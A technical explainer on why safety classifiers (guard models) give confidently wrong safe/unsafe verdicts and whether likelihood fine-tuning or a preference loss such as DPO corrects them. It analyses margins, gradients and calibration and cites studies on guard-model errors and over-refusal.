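# Likelihood fine-tuning and preference losses on confidently wrong safety judgments

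## What it means for a safety judgment to be confidently wrong

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one to check what users ask, what the chatbot answers, or both, and to block whatever it labels unsafe. Most current classifiers are language models trained further on labelled examples. They sometimes give the wrong label with near certainty. For example, a classifier might give "unsafe" a probability of 99.9% on a harmless question about how to kill a mosquito.

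Developers who find such an error can train the classifier further in two main ways. Likelihood fine-tuning (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning) raises the probability of the right label. A preference loss raises the probability of the right label relative to that of the wrong one. Practitioners often say that likelihood fine-tuning leaves near-certain errors in place and that a preference loss removes them. Judging that claim requires a measure of how wrong a classifier is.

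### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, it computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In the safety classifier design that *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced, the model's input contains the conversation to judge and a safety policy that lists and describes categories of harm. The first token of the output is the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability also serves as the classifier's confidence. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local language use, takes the first token's softmax probability as the classifier's score.

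Tokens other than the two labels also receive a little probability. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, leave them out and rescale:

$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $z$ is the logit of each label. A more convenient quantity for following an error through training is the verdict margin, the log-probability of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one:

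$$m(x)=\log p(\text{correct}\mid x)-\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)$$

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the correct label has a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.999, the margin is about −6.9 nats, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 against the right answer. A wrong verdict has a margin of −2.2 at 90% confidence and −4.6 at 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore changes the margin about as much as going from 90% to 99%, although the difference in percentage points is much smaller. Training has to raise the margin above zero before the verdict changes.

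### How often classifiers are confidently wrong

Guard models are often highly confident. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts at 90 to 100% confidence. This confidence would be harmless if it matched the models' accuracy. To check, the researchers grouped verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, a measure called expected calibration error. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%.

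In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measure confidently wrong judgments directly, which an average gap does not do. Their overconfident error rate is the share of all test examples that a classifier gets wrong with confidence above 90%, which means a margin below −2.2. A classifier can therefore lower its rate by making fewer mistakes or by being less sure of the ones it makes. They compare twelve existing guards with their own LLaDA-Guard, which scores how well the text fits each label instead of predicting the label from the text. LLaDA-Guard had a low overconfident error rate and low calibration error. Qwen3Guard was the best of all at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it was substantially higher on both error measures. A classifier can evidently rank well on average and still be confidently wrong on a group of inputs.

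Two other measures from the same study indicate how far wrong these errors can be. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and true label, so no single example can add more than 1. The negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, and a wrong verdict at 99.9% adds 6.9. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B have similar Brier scores across seven datasets, 0.127 and 0.119, but their negative log-likelihoods are 1.69 and 0.40 nats per example. If wrong verdicts account for nearly all of both of Llama Guard 4's totals, its average wrong verdict adds about 13 nats, which corresponds to odds of several hundred thousand to one. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that some classifiers make errors with much more confidence than in the 99.9% example.

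Lek and colleagues also studied how such certainty arises by revealing test prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recomputing the verdict at each step. In several guards, the probability of "unsafe" jumped from low to near-certain as soon as a short suspicious fragment appeared, such as a mention of credit card details, even when the rest of the prompt made the request harmless. On a set of benign prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions), WildGuard raised one of its few false alarms at 99.44% confidence, a margin of −5.2.

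Some of the errors in these counts may reflect disagreement about policy. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) had two large models re-judge ten public benchmark sets under a single safety policy, and dropped every item whose original label both models found to conflict with that policy. This removed 16.0% of requests and 16.2% of responses. On BeaverTails, one of the sets in the LLaDA-Guard comparison, it removed 22.3%. A guard trained on one policy and scored on another will be counted as "confidently wrong" on items where it applies its own policy correctly. Labels therefore have to be checked before training a guard to remove confident errors, since a persistent error may be a correct judgment scored against a bad label.

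### Confidence on one wording

A margin applies only to one exact input. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested how it changes when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and filter out paraphrases that changed the meaning, then scored the responses and the remaining paraphrases with six guard models. In their opening example, a guard gives the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gives another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

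Their label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase lands on the other side of 0.5. They report it separately by the original's safety score:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
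| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Confident "safe" verdicts almost never changed, while between a third and three quarters of confident "unsafe" verdicts did. For Granite Guardian 8B, confident "unsafe" verdicts were less stable than ambiguous scores.

These rates should be discounted somewhat, because the bins start at 75% confidence, well below the 90% used for the overconfident error rate, and a single deviant paraphrase is enough to count. The "unsafe" bins may also have held few responses, judging by values such as 50, 60 and 75%. In addition, the filter accepted some pairs that were not paraphrases. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the researchers' working threshold were true paraphrases, before any further cutoff on the filter's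 own confidence. One accepted pair changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", arguably a different instruction, and moved Llama Guard 3's score from 0.21 to 0.90.

That objection does not apply to a smaller set of refusals, which people wrote and checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.981 across prompts, yet for at least one prompt the score fell 0.96 below that of the reference refusal. A model can therefore judge one refusal safe by a large margin and judge a nearly identical one unsafe. Correcting the verdict on the exact wording in the training set is thus weak evidence that training has fixed the problem.

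### Why a different threshold does not help

An operator can change a classifier's verdicts without training by moving the cutoff. By default, the classifier flags every input whose score $s=\log p(\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{safe})$ is above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Raising the cutoff by $t$ is equivalent to subtracting $t$ from every score. Harmless inputs gain $t$ nats of margin, harmful inputs lose $t$, and the order of the inputs doesn't change. The harmless question at 99.9% has a score of 6.9, so the operator must set the cutoff above 6.9 to let it through, which also lets through every harmful request with a lower score.

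Ovalle and colleagues measured the effect of confidently wrong judgments on 3,195 requests of their own, 1,479 of them harmful. For each model, they chose one cutoff that flagged at most 10% of the safe requests and another that flagged at most 5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model working from a written policy, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit and 46.6% at the 5% limit. It caught 602 fewer harmful requests when the limit fell from 171 false alarms to 85. The researchers attribute this to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 or 1, which gives wrongly flagged requests about the same scores as rightly flagged ones, so no cutoff separates them. Their own classifier, trained to output graded scores, fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. Because they built both the benchmark and this classifier, the size of its lead deserves some caution, but DeepSeek's drop between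 the two cutoffs does not depend on that comparison.

Recalibration has the same limit. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant $T$, which shrinks every margin without changing its sign. Pinneri and Louizos applied it to Llama Guard 3 8B with $T=5$. Calibration error fell from 0.256 to 0.174, but accuracy stayed at 72.45%. At that setting, the model's confidence in a wrong verdict would drop from 99.9% to 80%, but the verdict would stay the same.

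Liu and colleagues also tried dividing each label's probability by the one the model gives it on an empty input. In log-probabilities, this again shifts every prompt's score by the same amount. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% on a single space, so the correction moves all its scores toward "unsafe". Its calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 5.0% to 25.5% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. A constant shift can't change the order of the scores, so a developer has to change the model's weights to move one harmless question past the harmful ones.

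### The two losses

Likelihood fine-tuning shows the model an input $x$ with its correct output $y^{+}$ and minimises the cross-entropy loss, which *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) writes as a sum over training examples. For one example it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log p(y^{+}\mid x)$$

For a safety classifier, $y^{+}$ is the correct verdict. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and it is 6.9 in the running example.

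Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the preference loss that most of the relevant experiments use. It needs a pair, a chosen output and a rejected one, and it needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the classifier that usually dates from just before preference training. When the pair consists of the right and the wrong verdict, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(x)-m_{\text{ref}}(x)\,]\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

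where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's margin on the same input. The loss falls as the margin improves on where it stood in the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how much improvement the loss keeps asking for, and a small value asks for more. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which trained a small Qwen model with several methods on identical data, used $\beta=0.05$, the fine-tuning labels as chosen outputs and, on its classification tasks, randomly drawn incorrect labels as rejected ones.

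### The claim and what would test it

The claim is that confident errors stall under likelihood fine-tuning but flip under a preference loss such as DPO. An error stalls when its margin stays negative while the average loss falls, and it flips when its margin crosses zero and the output becomes correct.

Published results are mixed. *DT-Guard* (2026) trained a safety classifier on hard cases in two stages. Likelihood fine-tuning raised average F1, a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, from 0.860 to 0.864, and DPO then raised it to 0.878. But fine-tuning used samples that the model never answered correctly, while DPO used samples that it answered correctly on some attempts and not others. The first group is much closer to confident errors, so DPO was tested on easier cases. By contrast, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that three attempts to use DPO to stop a Portuguese-language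 chat model from complying with harmful requests all failed, even though DPO can fit its training pairs perfectly.

A direct test would start from one trained classifier and list its confident errors, with people checking the labels. Two copies would then train on the same examples, one with each loss and each at its own best learning rate. The researchers would track the margin of every listed error. They would count the errors each copy corrected on the training wordings, on paraphrases and among confident errors held out of training, as well as the correct verdicts that became wrong.

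Safety verdicts are unusually well suited to comparing likelihood fine-tuning with preference losses. There are only two labels, so the right label also identifies the wrong one, and a preference pair adds no information to the label. Any difference in flipped verdicts would have to come from how the losses act on a large negative margin. The first half of the claim, that likelihood fine-tuning does not correct confident errors, is therefore more surprising than the second, because cross-entropy has its largest gradient on those errors.

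## Why cross-entropy can stall although its gradient is largest on confident errors

The gradient of cross-entropy on the verdict token is largest when the classifier is confident in the wrong verdict, so a vanishing gradient, which people often blame, does not explain a stall. Confident errors can persist for other reasons, which a developer can tell apart by measuring the right quantities during training.

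### The gradient on a verdict

Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps. At each step it computes how the loss depends on every weight in the model, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. An example affects the weights through the logits, so the derivative of its loss with respect to the logits measures how strongly it pushes on the output. Written in logits, the cross-entropy loss for one token is

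$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y^{+}\mid x)=-z_{y^{+}}+\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v}$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbb{1}[v=y^{+}]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the target. Descent moves against it, so the correct logit rises in proportion to $1-p(y^{+})$ and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

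With only two verdicts, $p(\text{correct})=\sigma(m)$ and the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The push on the margin is then

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=1-p(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

When a classifier gives the correct verdict a probability of 95%, the gradient on that verdict's logit has size 0.05. When it labels a harmless question "unsafe" at 99.9%, $p(\text{correct})=0.001$ and the gradient has size 0.999, almost the maximum of 1. Training lowers the "unsafe" logit as strongly as it raises the "safe" one. The loss formula contains only the probability of the correct verdict, but the softmax computes that probability from both logits.

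Under squared error, the gradient does vanish on confident errors. For the loss $(1-p)^2$, which the Brier score uses, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude $2p(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.001$ that is about 0.002, some 500 times smaller than under cross-entropy. The gradient shrinks because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which Ren (2025) derives in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* and which is tiny whenever the model is nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. Gradient clipping and some robust losses also limit the influence of confident errors, but a developer has to add them to plain cross-entropy.

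Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a version of the small-gradient explanation in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. They argue that small updates during fine-tuning leave a model overrating bad steps in a solution. But their gradient formula is also prediction minus target, so the update is small only where the prediction is already close to the target, and a confident error on a training example can't produce a small update. The persistent errors they describe arise in contexts that the training data barely cover. They propose an extra loss term that raises each logit in proportion to its probability. For a verdict with $p(\text{correct})=0.001$, this term would raise the wrong logit 999 times as fast as the right one.

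The push never exceeds 1, but an error's margin can start any distance below zero. Suppose that a push of 1 raises the margin by one nat per unit of training. An error that starts at margin $m_0$ then takes $-m_0+1-e^{m_0}$ units to reach zero. This is 3.1 units for an error at 90% confidence, 7.9 at 99.9%, and 14 for a margin of −13, the rough average estimated for Llama Guard 4's wrong verdicts. The time therefore grows only roughly linearly as the starting margin gets more negative. After the flip, the same verdict takes another 10.2 units to go from 50% to 90% confidence in the right label. A confident error trained by itself should therefore flip without difficulty.

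### Errors that survive fine-tuning

Models can still get training examples wrong after the training loss converges. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models to convergence, then tested them on their own training data, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. They counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose the correct answer in five attempts. Across ten datasets, none of them about safety, 15.3% of examples were unlearned. Some of these failures may come from the change of format, since the models had trained on free text.

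The researchers sorted the unlearned examples by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The base model lacks the necessary knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later training data displaced the example | 17.4% |
| Too little training | 14.6% |
| Training examples contradict each other | 14.1% |
| The label contradicts what the base model learned before | 13.2% |

The shares add up to 78%. The last row is the closest to a confident error on a safety verdict. Xue and colleagues searched for such cases by looking for questions on which the base model already assigned high probability to a wrong answer, and they write that these errors "tend to resist correction during fine-tuning". They did not track the margins of individual errors, so the remark does not establish that confidence caused the resistance.

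To reduce these conflicts, the researchers retrieved documents on the disputed facts, mixed them with general text, continued pre-training on the mixture, and then fine-tuned again. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC, a set of school science questions, the share of questions in conflict fell from 12.3% to 8.8%. Pre-training also minimises cross-entropy, so the same kind of loss removed some confident errors once the training data changed. It is therefore worth checking the data and training set-up for causes of a stall before blaming the loss.

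### A verdict at the end of a long rationale

Some guards write a rationale before the verdict, and standard fine-tuning then averages the loss over every output token. If the rationale has 200 tokens, a one-token verdict with $p(\text{correct})=0.001$ contributes only 0.999/201, or about 0.005, to the averaged push. If the rationale tokens have an average probability of 0.7, their pushes add up to about 60 times the verdict's. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises the same objection to fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, which gives every token equal weight although only a few determine whether the answer is right.

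The verdict contributes only a small share of each update. Dividing by 201 does no harm in itself, because a larger learning rate would undo it. A rationale can also keep the model's error from showing up in the training loss. During fine-tuning, the verdict follows the dataset's rationale, which argues for the correct label. The model can easily predict "safe" after a rationale that concludes the request is harmless, so the loss on the verdict token may be close to zero. The same model may still conclude "unsafe" when it writes its own rationale. The gradient from the verdict token is then small because the rationale used in training differs from the one that leads the model to the wrong verdict.

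In *ToxiFrench*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to counter the dilution in a classifier of toxic French forum comments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a rationale and then a label. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they multiplied the label's weight in the loss by a constant such as 5 and divided the rationale's weight by the same constant. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82.3% to 85.7%. The model caught 84.7% of toxic comments, up from 71.8%, but false alarms on non-toxic comments also rose, from 7.1% to 13.3%. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a general shift toward answering "toxic", which a different cutoff could have produced without further training.

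A more controlled comparison found little or no dilution in one model. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guards on 127,465 examples, once with rationales and once with verdicts alone, keeping everything else the same. On a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters, average F1 was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without. On the much smaller T5-base, it was 72.97 with rationales and 80.02 without. Na suggests that this drop comes from exposure bias, in which a model trains on reference text but has to continue its own text when used.

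Classifiers with equal F1 can make different numbers of confident errors. When Na allowed only 1% false alarms, a verdict-only classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a reasoning guard trained on the same corpus caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores clustered near 0 and 1, as did those of the reasoning model that Ovalle and colleagues tested. Na's two guards also differ in architecture and training method, so the rationale may not be the cause of the difference.

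Rationales seem to have little effect on verdicts. When Na had a guard rewrite its rationale several times, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar test on another guard, in which 2.5% of verdicts on text changed. If the prompt alone largely determines the verdict, then in fine-tuning with long rationales, most of the loss comes from text that follows from the judgment the training was meant to correct.

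A developer can detect dilution by recording the verdict's margin separately from the total loss, once after the reference rationale and once after the model's own. A large difference between the two margins means the training text hides the error. If both are strongly negative, the developer can retrain with a higher weight on the verdict, or on the verdict alone, and count how many verdicts flip.

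### How training on one example moves another

Even a classifier that outputs only a verdict does not learn its examples in isolation, because all of them change the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study fine-tuning by breaking down the influence of each update on other predictions. For a step on a training example $x_u$ with label $y_u$, the change in the log-probabilities on another example $x_o$ is approximately

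$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient derived above, prediction minus target. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ is the product of the two examples' gradients with respect to the weights. It measures how similar the two examples are for the model, meaning how much a weight change that alters the output on $x_u$ also alters the output on $x_o$. The term $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, so that the probabilities still sum to one. The approximation omits terms of order $\eta^2$, which are small when the learning rate is small.

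For two verdicts, the formula reduces to a single line about the score $s=\log p(\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{safe})$:

$$\Delta s(x_o)\approx\eta\,k(x_o,x_u)\,\big[y_u-p(\text{unsafe}\mid x_u)\big]$$

where $y_u$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and $k$ is the inner product of the two scores' gradients. A harmful training example therefore raises the score of every input with a positive $k$, including harmless inputs that resemble it.

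Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. Training a network on an image of a 4 also made it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for a 0. Similarities between digits changed in size during training, but their ranking stayed fairly stable after roughly the first 30 of 1,000 epochs.

### Outnumbered errors

Suppose a training set contains 10 harmless prompts that the classifier labels "unsafe" at 99.9%, and 990 harmful ones that it labels correctly at 95%. Each error contributes a logit gradient of magnitude 0.999, for a total of about 10 toward "safe". The correct examples contribute only 0.05 each, but their total is 49.5 toward "unsafe". If all 1,000 prompts rely on the same features, so that $k$ is the same for every pair, the net update is toward "unsafe" and the errors get worse.

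When the harmful prompts have gone from 95% to 99%, the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts have risen by about 1.65 nats, so the margin of each error has dropped from −6.9 to −8.6. Yet the average loss has fallen by a fifth, from 0.120 to 0.096, and accuracy has stayed at 99%. A developer who watches only average loss and accuracy would see a normal training run.

At 99% confidence, the 990 majority examples contribute a total gradient of 990 × 0.01 = 9.9, which nearly balances the opposing 10 from the errors. The model can then correct the errors only if it has features that distinguish the two groups. If it does, it should start to correct them, because the errors' gradient along those features is still close to its maximum while the majority's has become small.

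Ren observed such a reversal in simulated data with three classes. Some points lay close to the centre of one class but were labelled as another. Over a run of about 80 epochs, the network's predictions for these points moved first toward their neighbours' class and later toward the given label. The neighbours' gradients dominated early on but shrank as the network learned those examples, while the gradient from each differently labelled point remained large. By this account, an example that is outnumbered flips later but still flips, provided that the model can tell the examples apart and training continues long enough.

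Delaval and colleagues found that the frequency of toxic examples in training had a large effect on their toxicity classifier. Only 4% of their 52,274 training comments were toxic. Before fine-tuning, the model caught 65.6% of toxic comments in the test set when given a detailed prompt, but after ordinary fine-tuning it caught only 26.7%. Repeating the toxic examples more often in training raised this to 71.8% with the same loss function. The test set was half toxic, so some of the drop occurred because the model had learned to expect few toxic comments, and a lower cutoff for labeling a comment toxic would probably have recovered part of it. They also did not report how confident the model was about the toxic comments it missed.

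The corresponding measurement sums $1-p(\text{correct})$ at each checkpoint, separately over the confident errors and over the correctly classified examples with the opposite label that most resemble them, such as those with the largest $k$. If the errors' margins fall while the second sum is larger than the first, and rise after the second sum has shrunk, the errors were outnumbered. Giving the errors more weight should then make their predictions flip sooner.

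### Harmless prompts the model cannot tell apart

A lasting stall occurs when the model has no feature with which to separate the errors from correct examples. Take a trigger word such as "kill", and suppose that 1 in 10 training prompts containing it is harmless. If the model cannot distinguish the harmless prompts from the rest, it has to give all of them the same probability $q$ of being harmless. The average loss over the group is

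$$-0.1\log q-0.9\log(1-q)$$

which has its minimum at $q=0.1$. At this point each harmless prompt pushes with a force of 0.9, and the nine harmful prompts for each harmless one push back with 0.1 apiece, also 0.9 in total. The gradients are not small, but they cancel. Every harmless prompt keeps a margin of −2.2 and the wrong verdict, however long training continues.

Cross-entropy has worked as designed here. *Know When You're Wrong* explains that minimising it matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true frequency gives the best expected score. If 10% of the prompts with the trigger word are harmless, a classifier that gives each of them a 10% chance of being harmless is well calibrated on this group but wrong about every harmless prompt in it.

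The example also limits how much inseparable features can explain. Fine-tuning would move a harmless prompt that starts at 99.9% "unsafe" from −6.9 to −2.2, most of the way to zero, before it stopped. Cross-entropy would leave the error at 99.9% only if about 1 in 1,000 of the indistinguishable prompts were harmless. If a developer has collected many corrected examples and the errors are still at −6.9, inseparable features alone probably don't explain them.

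In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured such overlap in chat models that learn to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Llama model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then applied the influence decomposition to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether a refusal follows. The similarity $\mathcal{K}$ between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", was high from the start and changed little during fine-tuning. Refusals learned on harmful prompts spread to the look-alikes and, for a time, even to ordinary requests, whose refusal probability reached about 10% in the smallest model.

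The researchers also added harmless look-alikes from the XSTest benchmark, with proper answers, to the fine-tuning data. Afterwards they tested the models on prompts from the same benchmark. This table gives the share that each model answered:

| Model | Without look-alikes in training | With look-alikes in training | With a separate contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 73% | 75% | 98% |
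| Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% | 74% | 93% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 79% | 84% | 93% |

Even after training directly on look-alikes, the models still refused 16% to 26% of them. In the last column, Lu and colleagues first used contrastive training to give harmful prompts and look-alikes different internal representations in the lower and middle layers, then fine-tuned with cross-entropy as before. The two groups' representations became measurably less similar, and the models answered far more of the look-alikes. The contrastive stage also used the XSTest prompts, but the gain extended to OR-Bench, a benchmark outside the training data. There, the larger Qwen model answered 53% of prompts after fine-tuning with look-alikes and 71% when the contrastive stage was added.

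This is good evidence that shared features can make errors persist under likelihood fine-tuning. However, the study concerns refusals by chat models and reports no margins for the refused prompts, so it is unclear how many of the refusals were confident errors.

A simple check is to compare the average probability of "harmless" within the suspect group with the group's actual share of harmless prompts. If the two match and the probability hardly varies within the group, cross-entropy has reached its minimum for the features available. The developer can then train a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones, and test it on held-out prompts. If the classifier fails, that suggests a problem with the representation, or inconsistent labels that no feature could predict.

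### Whole responses

When the verdict is a single token, raising the probability of the right label has to lower that of the wrong one, because the two sum to nearly one. This is not guaranteed when the output is a chat model's whole response, or a rationale with its verdict, because there are countless possible responses and the likelihood fine-tuning loss has no term for the particular wrong one that the developer wants to remove.

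In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot responses. They also tracked the log-probability of the rejected responses. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and rejected responses sometimes ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

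Hong and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy's lack of a direct penalty for tokens other than the correct one. The loss formula has no such penalty, but its gradient lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. It does this only at positions along the chosen response. Once a rejected response departs from the chosen one, its later tokens follow text that never occurs in training, so their probabilities change only through the influence of similar examples. Training on text on the same topic and in the same conversational style tends to raise them. For example, if the token where a 100-token response goes wrong loses 2 nats of log-probability and each of the other 99 gains 0.05, the log-probability of the whole response rises by almost 3 nats.

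More recent evidence also supports this. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked several models across epochs of likelihood fine-tuning and found that the average log-probability of their outputs kept rising, often while output quality fell. A wrong response can become more probable without training having stalled, because the correct response may be gaining faster, and the verdict margin corresponds to the difference between them.

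Developers can measure this by saving the model's current wrong response and tracking the log-probabilities of that response and the correct one at every checkpoint, both for the whole text and for the first token where the two differ. If the margin at that token improves while the wrong response as a whole gains probability, the increase comes from style and content that the two responses share. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't have this problem, so the *ORPO* result gives no reason to expect its verdicts to stall.

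### Too few updates

A confident error may also persist because training ends too soon. Developers often choose a low learning rate to preserve what a model already does well. If one update on an error raises its margin by at most half a nat, and other examples have no effect on it, an error at 90% confidence needs about 6 passes through the data to flip and one at 99.9% needs about 16. Na trained each guard for a single epoch, and Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for three or four. Updates on similar errors in the training data can speed up each other's correction, but an isolated error may not be corrected before training ends.

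The stopping rule can make this worse, because many developers stop training when validation accuracy no longer improves. An error whose margin has risen from −6.9 to −0.5 is most of the way to being corrected, but it still counts as one wrong verdict. Validation loss would show the progress, because that error's contribution falls from 6.9 to about 1.

Xue and colleagues tested longer training on four text classification datasets, adding epochs until validation performance stopped improving. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 88.2% to 90.1%. Extra epochs helped only slightly where the base model lacked the relevant knowledge. A longer schedule raised the average F1 of Na's verdict-only classifier from 82.90 to 83.37. Neither study reports how many confident errors the additional training corrected.

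Recording margins at each checkpoint would show whether a given classifier has stalled or was stopped too early. More updates with the same loss are warranted if the margin is still rising when training ends, but not if it has been flat for several epochs. Developers who add a preference stage after fine-tuning also need to control for the extra training, since that stage adds updates as well as changing the loss. The errors it corrects are evidence for the preference loss only if continuing likelihood fine-tuning for the same length of time, with an equally carefully chosen learning rate, fails to correct them.

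## What a pairwise loss does to the same error

For a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", DPO and cross-entropy are the same loss function with different constants. Both increase the margin of the correct verdict over the wrong one, but on a confident error DPO's gradient is much smaller at its usual settings. If preference training corrects more errors, the cause must be the constants, outputs longer than a verdict, or the choice of training examples.

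### The gradient on the margin

DPO replaced a more complicated procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the chat model to earn high reward without moving far from a reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem:

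$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best model, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$, which is very expensive to compute, cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, people prefer the first response with probability $\sigma$ of that difference. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss, whose push on the margin is

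$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m}=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[m-m_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

The sigmoid factor gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model prefers the wrong answer compared with the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common reading, that the weight is largest when the model "currently prefers the wrong answer", which is true only in this relative sense. Training usually starts from the reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. On the first step, a pair where the model puts 99.9% probability on the wrong verdict gets the same weight as one where it puts 99.9% on the right verdict. The weight rises above 1/2 only for pairs that have become worse since training began.

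For the 99.9% error, $m_{\text{ref}}=-6.9$. With $\beta=0.1$, the push starts at 0.05, as it would for any initial margin, and falls to 0.033 by the time the margin reaches zero. Under cross-entropy, the push on the same error starts at 0.999 and falls to 0.5 by the time the margin reaches zero.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fade more slowly. The weight drops to a tenth of its starting value after the margin improves by 29 nats at $\beta=0.1$, but only 10 nats at $\beta=0.3$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reverses this relationship by associating a large $\beta$ with a large required margin.

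### The same logistic loss

When the two labels share all the probability, $p(\text{correct})=\sigma(m)$, and the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m-m_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

DPO with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each verdict 50% ($m_{\text{ref}}=0$) is ordinary likelihood fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues describe their objective as binary cross-entropy. In general, its two classes are "the chosen response is better" and "the rejected response is better". For a safety classifier, these coincide with the two verdicts.

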